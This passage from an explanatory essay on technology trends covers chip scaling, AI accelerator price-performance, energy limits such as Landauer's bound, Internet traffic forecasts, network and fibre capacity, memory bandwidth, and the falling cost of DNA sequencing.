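Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the power density is unchanged. A new chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and runs no hotter than the old one.

This only works if the voltage keeps falling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, by 60 millivolts makes the leakage ten times as large. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that leakage was 0.01% of switching power when the features on chips were a micrometre wide, and about 10% when they were a tenth as wide. (CMOS is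 the standard way of building digital chips.) Manufacturers largely stopped lowering the voltage, which is still around 0.7 volts.

At a constant voltage, the energy per switch falls to 0.7 of its previous value instead of 0.34. If engineers still raised the switching rate by a factor of 1.4, each transistor would use as much power as before on half the area, so the power density would double with every generation. Engineers stopped raising the clock speed instead. The median machine in Nordhaus's data for 2000 to 2006 ran at 1.8 GHz, and an Nvidia H100, released in 2022, runs at 1.83 GHz.

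Forecasters then overestimated leakage, projecting in industry roadmaps from the early 2000s that it would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Manufacturers switched to FinFETs, transistors that leak far less because a raised fin gives better control over the current. A 2014 study that Ho and colleagues cite put leakage at under 2% of processor energy.

Since clock speeds stalled, most of the gains have come from doing more per clock cycle. Graphics chips have thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Since 2017 Nvidia's data-centre chips have also contained tensor cores, circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. Each core in the first version could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in one cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. AI programs can use these circuits almost constantly, but programs full of branching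 decisions can hardly use them.

Designers have also shortened the numbers that chips calculate with. A multiplier works roughly like long multiplication on paper, so halving the number of bits cuts the circuit to about a quarter of its size. According to Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the company's chips became about 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years. Nvidia attributes a factor of about 16 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to more complex instructions such as those of tensor cores, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. The remaining factor of two matches the theoretical gain from skipping zeros in the data. On a logarithmic scale, shorter numbers account for 40% of the improvement and manufacturing for 13%.

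### The price-performance of AI chips

The size of the price trend depends on how one treats these shorter numbers. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate trend to each number format, using 102 Nvidia data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. They argue that Nvidia's comparisons nearly double the apparent rate of progress by switching to shorter numbers over time.

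| Number format | Growth in peak speed per year | Growth in speed per dollar per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 62% | 41% |
| 32-bit | 51% | 31% |

The prices are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would add two or three percentage points to the last column. At these rates, speed per dollar doubles every 2.0 years for 16-bit numbers and every 2.5 years for 32-bit numbers. Speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed because chip prices rose by about 15% a year on average, and by 23% for the best chip of each year.

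Lower precision accounts for part of the 16-bit trend, because Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016 and Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. Comparing the two rows suggests that moving from 32 to 16 bits produced about a fifth of the growth in 16-bit speed per dollar, measured on a logarithmic scale. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because since 2020 the 32-bit series has relied on tensor cores that take 32-bit numbers but drop some of their digits before multiplying.

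Epoch AI removes the effect differently, by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations therefore has the same score in either format, and lower precision contributes nothing to Epoch's figure of 49% yearly growth between 2023 and 2025. Users who can work with shorter numbers get an extra gain, which would be about 15% a year if the usual format went from 16 bits to 8 over five years.

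Somewhat surprisingly, a measure that excludes this gain grew faster than the 41% that includes some of it. One reason is the late surge in Epoch AI's short series. Epoch AI also weights chips by buyers' spending and includes chips from other companies. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in GPU price-performance* estimated slower growth than either figure, with a doubling every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

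Prices also include profit margins, which can change without technical progress. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives about 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB300 about 2.3 times. But Google pays what its manufacturing partners charge for a TPU, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Stronger competition could therefore bring a one-time fall in the price of computation equal to several years of decline at the usual rate.

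Precision can't keep falling for long either. Nvidia's latest chips support 4-bit numbers, so only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. Developers also take time to adopt each format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projects that 8-bit training could be standard by around 2028 and 4-bit training might follow, if developers can keep it stable.

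Scientific computing has benefited less from these gains than AI has. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors would otherwise build up over millions of steps. On Nvidia chips with few 64-bit units, 64-bit performance per dollar grew only 4.9% a year, or a doubling every 14 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has fallen since 2022, as the company used the chip space for AI arithmetic. AMD's best chip of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit work.

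Memory also limits both. The rate at which Nvidia's chips can fetch data from memory has grown about 23% a year, far more slowly than their computing speed. For the best chips, the number of 16-bit operations they can do per byte fetched has grown 30% a year, or more than a hundredfold since 2007. A program that does only a few operations on each number it fetches will leave most of a modern chip idle.

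### Energy per computation

The energy efficiency of computers has improved about as steadily as their price has fallen. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports that Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. Koomey's later work with Samuel Naffziger put the doubling time at about 2.6 years from 2000 onward (Ho and colleagues give 2.7). The slower rate reduces the improvement per decade from a factor of about 80 to about 14.

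One would expect the end of Dennard scaling to cause a slowdown like this. While Dennard scaling lasted, each new generation of transistors used about a third as much energy per switch as the one before. With a constant voltage, each generation uses only about 30% less.

AI chips seem to have escaped the slowdown, partly through one-off gains from tensor cores and from moving to 16 bits. With those gains included, the 16-bit operations per watt of each year's best Nvidia chip doubled every 1.57 years from 2007 to 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, which matches Koomey's old rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, quoted by Ho and colleagues, estimates that graphics chips doubled their 32-bit efficiency only every 2.7 years. Dividing Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend for 32-bit speed, which includes tensor cores, by their trend for power gives a doubling time of about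 1.9 years. Tensor cores probably explain much of the difference between these two 32-bit figures. The rate of memory transfer per watt, which neither tensor cores nor the move to 16 bits improves much, doubled only every 3.9 years.

These figures use theoretical peak speeds and rated, not measured, power. Power per chip has also risen. Nvidia's leading chip of 2007 was rated at 171 watts, and the B300 of 2025 is rated at 1,100 watts.

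### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for one kind of operation, which is erasing information. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1 and a circuit resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the entropy of the cell falls by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. At an absolute temperature $T$, the minimum is

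$$E = kT \ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

at room temperature. Rolf Landauer of IBM published this argument in 1961.

The distance from today's chips is easy to work out if one knows how much energy a bit transition takes now. Take $10^{-17}$ joules, which is about what it takes to charge 100 nanometres of wire to 0.7 volts. (Transistors on an H100 are about 100 nanometres apart.) Dividing by the limit gives about 3,500, and

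$$\log_2 3500 \approx 12 \text{ halvings}, \qquad 12 \times 2.6 \text{ years} \approx 31 \text{ years}.$$

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* found a gap of a similar size in 2016. It calculated that, starting from an Intel server processor, doublings every 1.57 years would reach the limit in less than 18 years, after between 11 and 12 doublings. At 2.6 years per doubling, reaching it would take about 30 years.

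The answer depends on what counts as a bit transition. An H100 draws 700 watts and has 80 billion transistors that run at 1.83 GHz. If 10% of them switch in each cycle, which is typical, each switch uses about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ joules, including its share of the wiring. This adds two halvings, or five to six years. Ho and colleagues list between $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-13}$ joules for switching a whole logic gate, which would leave 15 to 25 halvings. The calculation can therefore give from about 30 to 65 years, even if the 2.6-year doubling time is right.

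### Why practical limits come sooner

Chips will probably stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit, at least with the present technology. Ho and colleagues estimated where, by adding up the energy that an ideal CMOS chip would need for one operation on 4-bit numbers:

$$E = Q N + C_L L N V^2$$

The left-hand term is for transistors. $Q$ is the energy per switch, and $N$ is the number of switches per operation. Thermal noise would randomly flip a transistor that worked at Landauer's limit, so reliable switching needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much energy, or somewhat more. The estimate of $N$ starts from a known circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers. The circuit needs at least about 300 transistors, of which roughly 30 switch in a given operation. Control circuits could raise this to 3,000.

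The other term is for the wires, where $C_L$ is the capacitance per metre of wire, $L$ the length of wire per switch and $V$ the voltage. Shrinking a chip doesn't reduce $C_L$ much, and it has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy, because this term is proportional to $V^2$, but Ho and colleagues expect errors and leakage to cancel the gain below about 0.1 volts.

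They gave each quantity a range and drew values at random many times. The central estimate was $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. They converted this to 16-bit numbers by assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which puts the limit at about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. Reaching it would take fewer than eight doublings, or 20 years if each doubling takes 2.6 years. Moving the estimate by one standard deviation in either direction changes the date by about six years.

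The conversion may make the limit look nearer than it is. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed of a real chip, whereas under the squared rule it would allow four times as many operations for the same energy. On paper, Nvidia's B300 can do $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ 4-bit operations per second at 1,100 watts, or about $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ per joule. This is a factor of 370 below the limit for 4-bit operations, even though the chip is three years newer than the H100.

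A limit on energy efficiency also limits how far the price of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became free and energy efficiency stopped improving after another factor of 207, the same amount of computing would still need about $15 of electricity, so its total cost could fall by a factor of at most about 2,300. If performance per dollar kept growing at Epoch AI's 49% a year, it would reach that limit in about 19 years. Cheaper electricity would allow the cost to fall further, though probably not by much, since the price of electricity has never fallen nearly as fast as the price of computing.

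All of this assumes chips that throw away the energy of each switch. Landauer's argument applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase any. In reversible computing, every step keeps enough information for the machine to run it backwards, so no two states merge into one. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, no known classical law sets a minimum energy for such computations. But the machine has to store intermediate results that an ordinary computer would overwrite, or take extra steps to undo them.

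The circuits would also have to recover the charge from each wire instead of letting it turn into heat, so they would have to switch slowly and with very precise timing. Ho and colleagues left such designs out of their estimate because they would need a substantially different kind of chip. Engineers have used the idea on a small scale. Some AMD processors from 2012 recycled part of the energy in their clock signal, and *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* reports that this cut their energy use by 24%.

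## Internet traffic and the capacity of links

Internet traffic depends on what people do with a technology, which has been harder to forecast than the technology's cost. As Coffman and Odlyzko recount in *Growth of the Internet* (2001), telephone companies around 1990 still expected traffic on their networks to grow about as fast as phone calls, by 10% a year. By the end of the decade, most people in the industry believed that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was actually doubling about once a year.

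### Doubling every 100 days

Until the end of 1994, nearly all long-distance Internet traffic in the United States crossed NSFNet, a government-funded network with good records. Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T, had to estimate traffic after that from the partial data that operators released.

| December of | Terabytes per month | Yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
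| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0× |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6× |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 1.9–2.2× |

The popular claim was therefore roughly true for two years, 1995 and 1996, when the web first became popular, but people kept repeating it for at least four more. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, the former head of the US telecommunications regulator wrote that in 1999 data traffic was doubling every 90 days. The head of Level 3, a company that sold fibre capacity, told financial analysts in 2000 that such growth proved supply could not meet demand. In a later message to network operators, *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, Odlyzko links the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days to WorldCom, whose UUNet unit ran the largest backbone.

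A short calculation would have refuted the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every three months. Doubling at that rate multiplies traffic by 16 each year, and by nearly 17 million in six years. Starting from NSFNet's 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, Americans would have been sending about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. That is 5 million bit/s for each of 150 million users, day and night, when most of them had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bit/s or less.

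The technology writer George Gilder made a milder prediction in 1995, that deployed bandwidth would triple every year. Gray wrote in 1999 that this prediction had so far been too low. Traffic growth supports his view, averaging a factor of 3.3 to 3.6 a year from 1994 to 2000. But this average, like Gray's seven-year doubling time for early computers, combines very different periods. By 2000 traffic was only doubling each year. If it had tripled every year after that, traffic in the United States alone in 2025 would have been more than 20 million times the actual world total.

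Coffman and Odlyzko expected the yearly doubling to continue until about 2010. Exact doubling would have brought American traffic to between 20 and 36 exabytes (EB, a million terabytes) a month, at least as much as Cisco, the network equipment maker, later estimated for the entire world in 2010. But they used "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year. At 70%, American traffic would have reached only 4 to 7 EB a month, a plausible share of the world total. Ten years of growth at 150% produces 47 times as much traffic as ten years at 70%, so the forecast allowed a very wide range of outcomes.

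They also gave reasons to think that streaming media would not dominate traffic. Video now makes up more than three quarters of mobile data.

A 1998 upgrade to JANET, the British academic network, is still useful evidence on whether supply or demand held traffic back. In May of that year, JANET doubled its link to North America from 45 to 90 Mbit/s. Daily records show that traffic from the United States rose by less than a third, and average utilisation fell from nearly 60% on working days to about 35%, although JANET's press release reported brisk use of the new capacity, with afternoon peaks above 80 Mbit/s.

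The pattern was similar over a longer period on the Swiss academic network's transatlantic link. Traffic grew 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. At those rates, utilisation would have fallen about fivefold. When the network tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in December 1998, traffic growth rose briefly and then returned to its usual rate. Odlyzko argues that people want quick responses, so they pay for fast links and leave them mostly idle, as they do with personal computers.

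Investors expected demand for fibre to outrun any possible supply, and they paid for far more than anyone needed. Coffman and Odlyzko blame the telecom crash of 2000 on the discovery of this excess. They found no sudden slowdown in traffic that could have caused the crash.

### Cisco's five-year forecasts

From 2008 to 2018, Cisco published regular forecasts of the world's Internet-protocol traffic. Unlike Gilder, Cisco added up expected numbers of users, devices and hours of video. These forecasts can be compared with Cisco's own later estimates for the same years:

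| Published | Year forecast | Forecast, EB per month | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2013 | 56 | 51 |
| 2010 | 2014 | 64 | 60 |
| 2011 | 2015 | 81 | 73 |
| 2012 | 2016 | 110 | 96 |
| 2013 | 2017 | 121 | 122 |

None of Cisco's forecasts was off by more than about 15%, which is very good for a quantity that more than doubled in each forecast period. However, Cisco checked them against its own model, which could contain the same errors in both years.

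Cisco's last forecast, from 2018, put traffic in 2022 at 4.8 zettabytes (ZB, a thousand exabytes). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates in *Despite the rise of mobile broadband* (2023) that fixed networks carried 4.4 ZB that year and mobile networks 0.9 ZB. The total of 5.3 ZB is about 10% above Cisco's forecast, but the two figures use different definitions, and Cisco could not have foreseen the pandemic, which caused a surge in 2020.

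Mobile traffic was harder to forecast. In 2011 Cisco expected 6.3 exabytes a month for 2015, but it later estimated that year's traffic at 3.7 exabytes a month. The forecast for 2016 was 50% too high. Phones moved much of their data over Wi-Fi, where it counts as fixed traffic, so a wrong assumption about how people connect can cause a large error in a mobile forecast while hardly changing the total.

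### The slowdown since the pandemic

World traffic grew about 30% a year between 2019 and 2022, but growth on fixed networks has since fallen below 20%. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) estimates that fixed networks carried 7.3 ZB in 2025, up from 6.2 ZB in 2024. Since 2021, fixed traffic has grown by an average of 16% a year and mobile traffic by 19%, which means doubling times of 4.7 and 4.0 years. Coffman and Odlyzko had rejected the possibility that growth in data traffic would return to the roughly 30% a year of the decades before the Internet, but it eventually fell well below that rate.

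The recent figures are estimates based on incomplete data. Only 29% of countries reported fixed traffic and 37% reported mobile traffic, according to ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*. ITU's *Growth in Internet traffic remains strong* (2024) put fixed traffic in 2024 at 6.0 ZB, and the ITU raised that estimate by 0.2 ZB a year later. A revision of that size can change one year's growth rate by several percentage points.

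On fixed networks in rich countries, limited demand is probably the main reason for slow growth. An average connection there carries 505 gigabytes a month, equivalent to a constant 1.5 Mbit/s. A gigabit line could carry about 650 times as much. Use is much higher in the evening than at night, but even a peak ten times the average would take up less than 2% of the line's capacity. A high-definition film needs roughly 5 Mbit/s, so 505 gigabytes is enough for more than seven hours of video a day. A household that already watches this much has little use for a faster line unless it finds something new to do online.

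A mobile subscription in a low-income country carries 2.2 gigabytes a month, about an eighth of the figure in high-income countries. People there would presumably use more data if it cost less.

### Why mobile data slowed down, and then sped up

Mobile traffic had been growing much faster, but its yearly growth fell from nearly 100% in 2018 to 20–25% in 2024. These figures come from *Mobile data traffic* (2025), a page by the Swiss telecommunications regulator ComCom that uses data from the equipment maker Ericsson.

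Cui, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Sensing and Communication*, blame weak demand. They argue that networks can now offer far more than most people need, because video, social media and navigation rarely require a gigabit per second. They also argue that developers have stopped producing applications that use much more data, and point out that daily active time per user fell in China between 2024 and 2025.

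Their own Chinese data could also mean that growth in mobile data use slowed because prices fell more slowly. After the launch of 4G in 2013, the price of a gigabyte fell by a factor of 20 in five years, and monthly use per person rose from 0.2 to 7.2 gigabytes, or 36-fold. After the launch of 5G in 2019, the price fell only by a factor of 2.5, and use rose from 7.2 to 20 gigabytes, or 2.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, use rose 1.2 times as much as the price fell in the first period and 1.1 times as much in the second, so people responded to cheaper data about as strongly as before. Spending, which is price times use, rose by 80% in the 4G period and by about 12% in the 5G period. If people have a nearly fixed budget for mobile data, traffic can grow only about as fast as the price falls.

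The figures fit a slowdown in supply at least as well as one in demand, but they do not establish the cause. Operators may have kept prices up because they saw that customers had little use for more data. The price per gigabyte also depends partly on how much data people use, since many pay a flat monthly fee.

The slowdown has also stopped, at least for now. Traffic on mobile networks worldwide reached 188 EB a month in the third quarter of 2025, up 20% on the year, according to Converge Digest. Ericsson's November 2026 *Mobility Report* (2026) puts the figure a year later at 229 EB, up 22%. According to Ericsson's *Mobile network traffic Q2 2026* (2026), growth rates fell slowly for years but have edged up since early 2025, mostly because of India, North America and video.

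AI has so far contributed little to the faster growth in mobile traffic. On one operator's network, consumer use of generative AI rose from 0.06% to 0.31% of traffic in 18 months. Wood (2026), in *The growth rate in mobile traffic has picked up*, also rules out AI as the driver. AI could have a larger effect on the direction of traffic. About 30% of the AI data on that network was uploaded from phones, compared with 10% of ordinary mobile data.

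Ericsson counts as mobile traffic the data used by homes that get their broadband from a mobile network through a fixed receiver, and some of the growth comes from these homes. Its forecasts imply that they account for about 30% of the traffic now and will account for 36% in 2032.

Ericsson expects growth to slow again. It forecasts 582 EB a month in 2032, 2.4 times the present level, which implies average growth of about 16% a year. In November 2025 it had also forecast growth of 16% a year, to 482 EB a month by 2031. One year of fast growth is weak evidence about a six-year average, but by June 2026 Ericsson had already raised its 2031 forecast to 515 EB, as TelecomLead's *Ericsson Mobility Report 2026* (2026) reports.

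### Nielsen's law and Edholm's law

Two well-known rules concern the speed of connections rather than the traffic on them. The web-usability researcher Jakob Nielsen proposed in 1998 that a high-end user's connection gets 50% faster every year, doubling in speed every 21 months. Cui and colleagues write that this has held remarkably well to the present.

It is easy to check roughly. Nielsen's series begins with the 300 bit/s modem he used in 1984. Growth of 50% a year for 42 years gives

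$$300 \times 1.5^{42} \approx 7.5 \times 10^9 \text{ bit/s}$$

or 7.5 Gbit/s in 2026. Google Fiber has sold 8 Gbit/s to American homes since 2023, and the Swiss provider Init7 has offered 25 Gbit/s since 2021. By the standard of what an enthusiast can buy, the law is still slightly too cautious. But if a high-end user is somebody with an ordinary gigabit line, real speeds are about five years behind schedule. Nielsen's definition is too vague to decide between these, and the law does not cover the average customer at all.

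Edholm's law, which Phil Edholm of the equipment maker Nortel proposed, divides connections into wired, nomadic (wireless, but used in one place) and mobile. According to the law, their data rates rise in parallel, doubling about every 18 months, with the slower kinds following the faster ones by a predictable delay. By 2004, when the law got its name, it described about 25 years of progress.

The highest rates in successive technical standards give a rough test:

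| | Earlier period | Doubling time | Later period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet (wired) | 10 Mbit/s in 1983 to 10 Gbit/s in 2002 | 1.9 years | to 800 Gbit/s in 2024 | 3.5 years |
| Wi-Fi (nomadic) | 11 Mbit/s in 1999 to 6.9 Gbit/s in 2013 | 1.5 years | to 23 Gbit/s in 2024 | 6.3 years |
| Mobile | 384 kbit/s in 2001 to 20 Gbit/s in 2019 | 1.1 years | no new generation yet | |

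Wi-Fi rates followed Edholm's law, a doubling every 18 months, almost exactly until 2013 and then fell far behind it. Mobile rates grew faster than the law predicted until 5G arrived in 2019. In its June report, Ericsson (2026) expects the first 6G services around 2030. Mobile rates would have to exceed 3 Tbit/s by then to keep up with the law, but the ITU's research targets for 6G go up to only 0.2 Tbit/s.

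The theoretical maximum rate has risen faster for mobile connections than for wired ones, narrowing the gap from a factor of 26,000 in the early 2000s to about 40. In practice, a phone in a crowded station gets a tiny fraction of the 20 Gbit/s maximum. Demand probably explains part of the slowdown in the growth of wireless rates, because few phones could use even the existing maximum. The rest has to do with how much data a channel can carry.

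### What one link can carry

In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs found the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data with as few errors as one likes:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

$C$ is the capacity in bits per second, $B$ the bandwidth in hertz, $S$ the signal power and $N$ the noise power. With less noise, a receiver can distinguish more signal levels, so each level can represent more bits. But each additional bit requires twice as many levels, which is why the logarithm appears.

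Raising the power of a strong signal therefore adds little capacity. If $S/N = 100$, each hertz carries $\log_2 101 = 6.66$ bit/s. Doubling the power raises this to $\log_2 201 = 7.65$, a gain of only 15%. Using the same extra equipment to double the frequency band is usually better. Even with no increase in total power, the wider band lets in twice the noise, so $S/N$ falls to 50, and the capacity becomes $2 \times \log_2 51 = 11.3$ bit/s for each of the original hertz, a gain of 70%.

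A telephone voice call uses a frequency band about 3,100 Hz wide. With a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, Shannon's formula gives a capacity of about 31,000 bit/s, and analogue modems reached 33,600 bit/s on good lines. The later 56,000 bit/s modems needed a digital connection at the provider's end, which removed one source of noise. ADSL2+ sends up to 24 Mbit/s over the same copper wires, about 700 times the 33,600 bit/s rate, by using a frequency band about 700 times as wide.

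Radio has no such unused space at convenient frequencies. Broadcasters, armed forces, satellites and other operators already occupy most of the range that passes easily through walls. Wide bands are empty at millimetre wavelengths, but those signals fade quickly and most obstacles block them, so an operator needs many more base stations. Cui and colleagues report that less than 1% of commercial 5G uses these bands. Operators can also divide a city into smaller cells that reuse the same frequencies, or send several signals at once through separate antennas. With all of these methods, each added unit of capacity costs money, which may be why the price of a gigabyte in China fell so slowly after 2019.

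### The limits of fibre

Glass fibre has a large bandwidth advantage over mobile networks. Standard fibre amplifiers cover a frequency band about 4.4 THz wide, more than a thousand times the combined width of all the bands a typical mobile operator owns.

Engineers needed decades to use the full capacity of optical fibre. Early systems switched a single laser on and off. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, carriers and equipment makers thought around 1990 that one channel of at most 10 Gbit/s would be enough, and around 1995 that eight channels would be, each using a slightly different wavelength of light. Systems soon carried 80 or more. An amplifier made of erbium-doped glass can strengthen all the channels at once, so adding a channel doesn't require new amplifiers along the route.

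From about 2010, engineers also packed more data into each wavelength. New receivers could measure the light's phase as well as its strength, and separate two signals with different polarisations. A pulse could then carry eight or more bits instead of one.

Both methods are now close to their limit, because glass behaves badly in strong light. Its refractive index changes slightly with the intensity, so a powerful signal distorts itself and its neighbours. This distortion acts like noise that grows with the cube of the power. If $P$ is the power of the signal, $N_a$ the noise of the amplifiers and $a$ a constant that depends on the fibre and its length, then

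$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{P}{N_a + aP^3}$$

The ratio rises with $P$ at low power and peaks when $aP^3 = N_a/2$, where the distortion is half as strong as the amplifier noise. Raising the power further lowers the ratio. Better amplifiers help very little. Halving their noise raises the maximum ratio by a factor of $2^{2/3}$, or about 1.6, which adds about 10% to the capacity if the maximum was 100 before.

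With $S/N = 100$ and two polarisations, the standard frequency band can carry $2 \times 4.4 \times 10^{12} \times 6.66$, or about 59 Tbit/s. The exact limit depends on the distance, but commercial systems already carry tens of terabits per second, so better coding cannot increase their capacity another tenfold.

The remaining options are to use more frequency bands, more cores within a fibre, or more fibres. In 2024 a team led by NICT, Japan's communications research institute, sent 402 Tbit/s through 50 km of ordinary fibre by using 37.6 THz of bandwidth, more than eight times the usual amount. In 2023 NICT had sent 22,900 Tbit/s through a special fibre with 38 cores, each carrying three different patterns of light. Those 114 parallel paths carried an average of about 200 Tbit/s each, roughly half the rate achieved in ordinary fibre a year later.

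Undersea cables have gained capacity in the simplest way, by adding fibres. MAREA, a transatlantic cable completed in 2017, has eight pairs of fibres and a design capacity of 160 Tbit/s. Dunant has 12 pairs and 250 Tbit/s, and the more recent Anjana has 24 pairs and 480 Tbit/s. The capacity of each pair has stayed at about 20 Tbit/s. An undersea cable's amplifiers get their electricity from the shore, which limits the total power, and by Shannon's formula the same power can carry more data when it is spread over many fibres.

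Hollow fibres may eventually get around the limit, because light travels through them mostly in air, which distorts it far less than glass does. Researchers have recently made some with lower losses than ordinary fibre, but manufacturing them in large amounts is a separate challenge.

In *From Scaling Disparities to Integrated Parallelism* (2017), Peter Winzer and David Neilson of Bell Labs compared long-term growth in traffic and in the technologies that produce and process data with slower progress in optical components. Interface speeds had been rising by only about 20% a year. They warned that the ratio of required to available network capacity could quadruple every five years, or grow by 32% a year. They predicted that by 2024 operators would need interfaces of 10 Tbit/s and transmission systems of 1 Pbit/s.

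In 2024 the fastest commercial interfaces ran at 1.6 Tbit/s, and the shortage had not appeared. Components progressed about as slowly as Winzer and Neilson had expected. Demand would have had to grow by nearly 60% a year to outgrow them by 32% a year. According to the ITU, traffic grew by 24% a year between 2019 and 2025, only slightly faster than the components, and operators could make up the difference with more fibres. But the ITU counts what end users send and receive, so its figures leave out the traffic between data centres.

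Parallel fibres remove the limit on total capacity, but they don't lower the cost per bit as extra wavelengths did, because doubling the number of fibres requires nearly twice as many amplifiers and transceivers. Winzer and Neilson therefore argued for building many of these devices into one component, as chipmakers did with transistors.

### Links inside computers

The shortest links have fallen furthest behind computing speed. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Amir Gholami and colleagues compared server hardware over 20 years. Every two years, peak computing speed grew by a factor of 3, bandwidth between processor and memory by 1.6, and bandwidth between chips by 1.4.

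| | Growth per year | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 73% | 59,000× |
| Memory bandwidth | 26% | 110× |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth | 18% | 29× |

The rate for memory is close to the 23% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data-centre chips. Links between Nvidia's chips have improved faster than those in the table, from 160 gigabytes per second on the P100 in 2016 to 1,800 on the B200 in 2024, or 35% a year. The chips' 16-bit speed grew by almost 80% a year over the same period.

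One reason is that when a chip has room for four times as many transistors, only twice as many wires fit along its edge. Another is the energy needed to move data. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from external memory takes over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

How much this matters depends on how often a program reuses each number it fetches. An H100 can do about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations and fetch $3.35 \times 10^{12}$ bytes per second, so a program must do about 295 operations per byte to keep it busy. Adding two long lists of numbers takes one operation for every six bytes moved (two numbers in and one out), so the chip would be idle more than 99.9% of the time.

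Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ operations, but the chip needs to move only three matrices, or $6n^2$ bytes. That is $n/3$ operations per byte, so the arithmetic units can stay busy if $n$ is larger than about 900. AI training consists largely of such multiplications, which is an important reason it has benefited so much from recent chips.

The requirement is stricter for work that spans several chips. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to other chips in the same server, and typically 50 to the rest of the data centre. To keep the chip busy, a program has to do about 2,200 operations for each byte it sends within the server and 20,000 for each byte it sends across the network.

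Memory bandwidth is limited by supply. Processors sit idle because their data arrive too slowly, whereas home connections sit idle because people have nothing more to send. Buyers pay a high premium for the stacks of fast memory next to an AI chip, and chip designers use space for storing data that could have held more arithmetic units. A projection in FLOP/s will overstate progress for any program that cannot reuse its data enough, including many simulations of weather and fluids, whose speed has tracked memory bandwidth more closely than FLOP/s.

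## How fast scientific and everyday sensors have improved

Unlike memory chips and network links, which move existing data, sensors collect new data about the physical world. No single trend describes their progress, because improving one kind, such as pressure gauges, doesn't necessarily improve another, such as telescopes. Zook and Schroeder classified about 100 kinds of commercial sensor.

Even for one kind of sensor, three quantities must be tracked separately: the cost of a measurement, the speed or resolution of one instrument, and the number of instruments in use. According to *Trends in IT Innovation to Build a Next Generation Bioinformatics Solution*, a DNA sequencing machine read about 115,000 bases (letters of the genetic code) a day in 2001. The manufacturer Ultima Genomics (2026) claims that its newest machine can sequence up to 60,000 human genomes a year, reading each position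 30 times on average. That is about 15 trillion bases a day, or 130 million times as many. The cost per base has fallen much less, by a factor of perhaps 8 million, because the new machines and their chemicals are expensive. One machine would still need about 17 years to sequence the million samples in one planned study, so the laboratory will use a fleet of them.

### DNA sequencing

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of reading DNA at the centres it funds. Its figures include labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the instruments, whose cost it spreads over three years. They leave out most of the analysis, such as assembling the sequence and interpreting it.

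| Period | Cost per human genome | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 – October 2015 | $7,700 to $1,250 | 1.5 years |
| October 2015 – May 2022 | $1,250 to $525 | 5.3 years |

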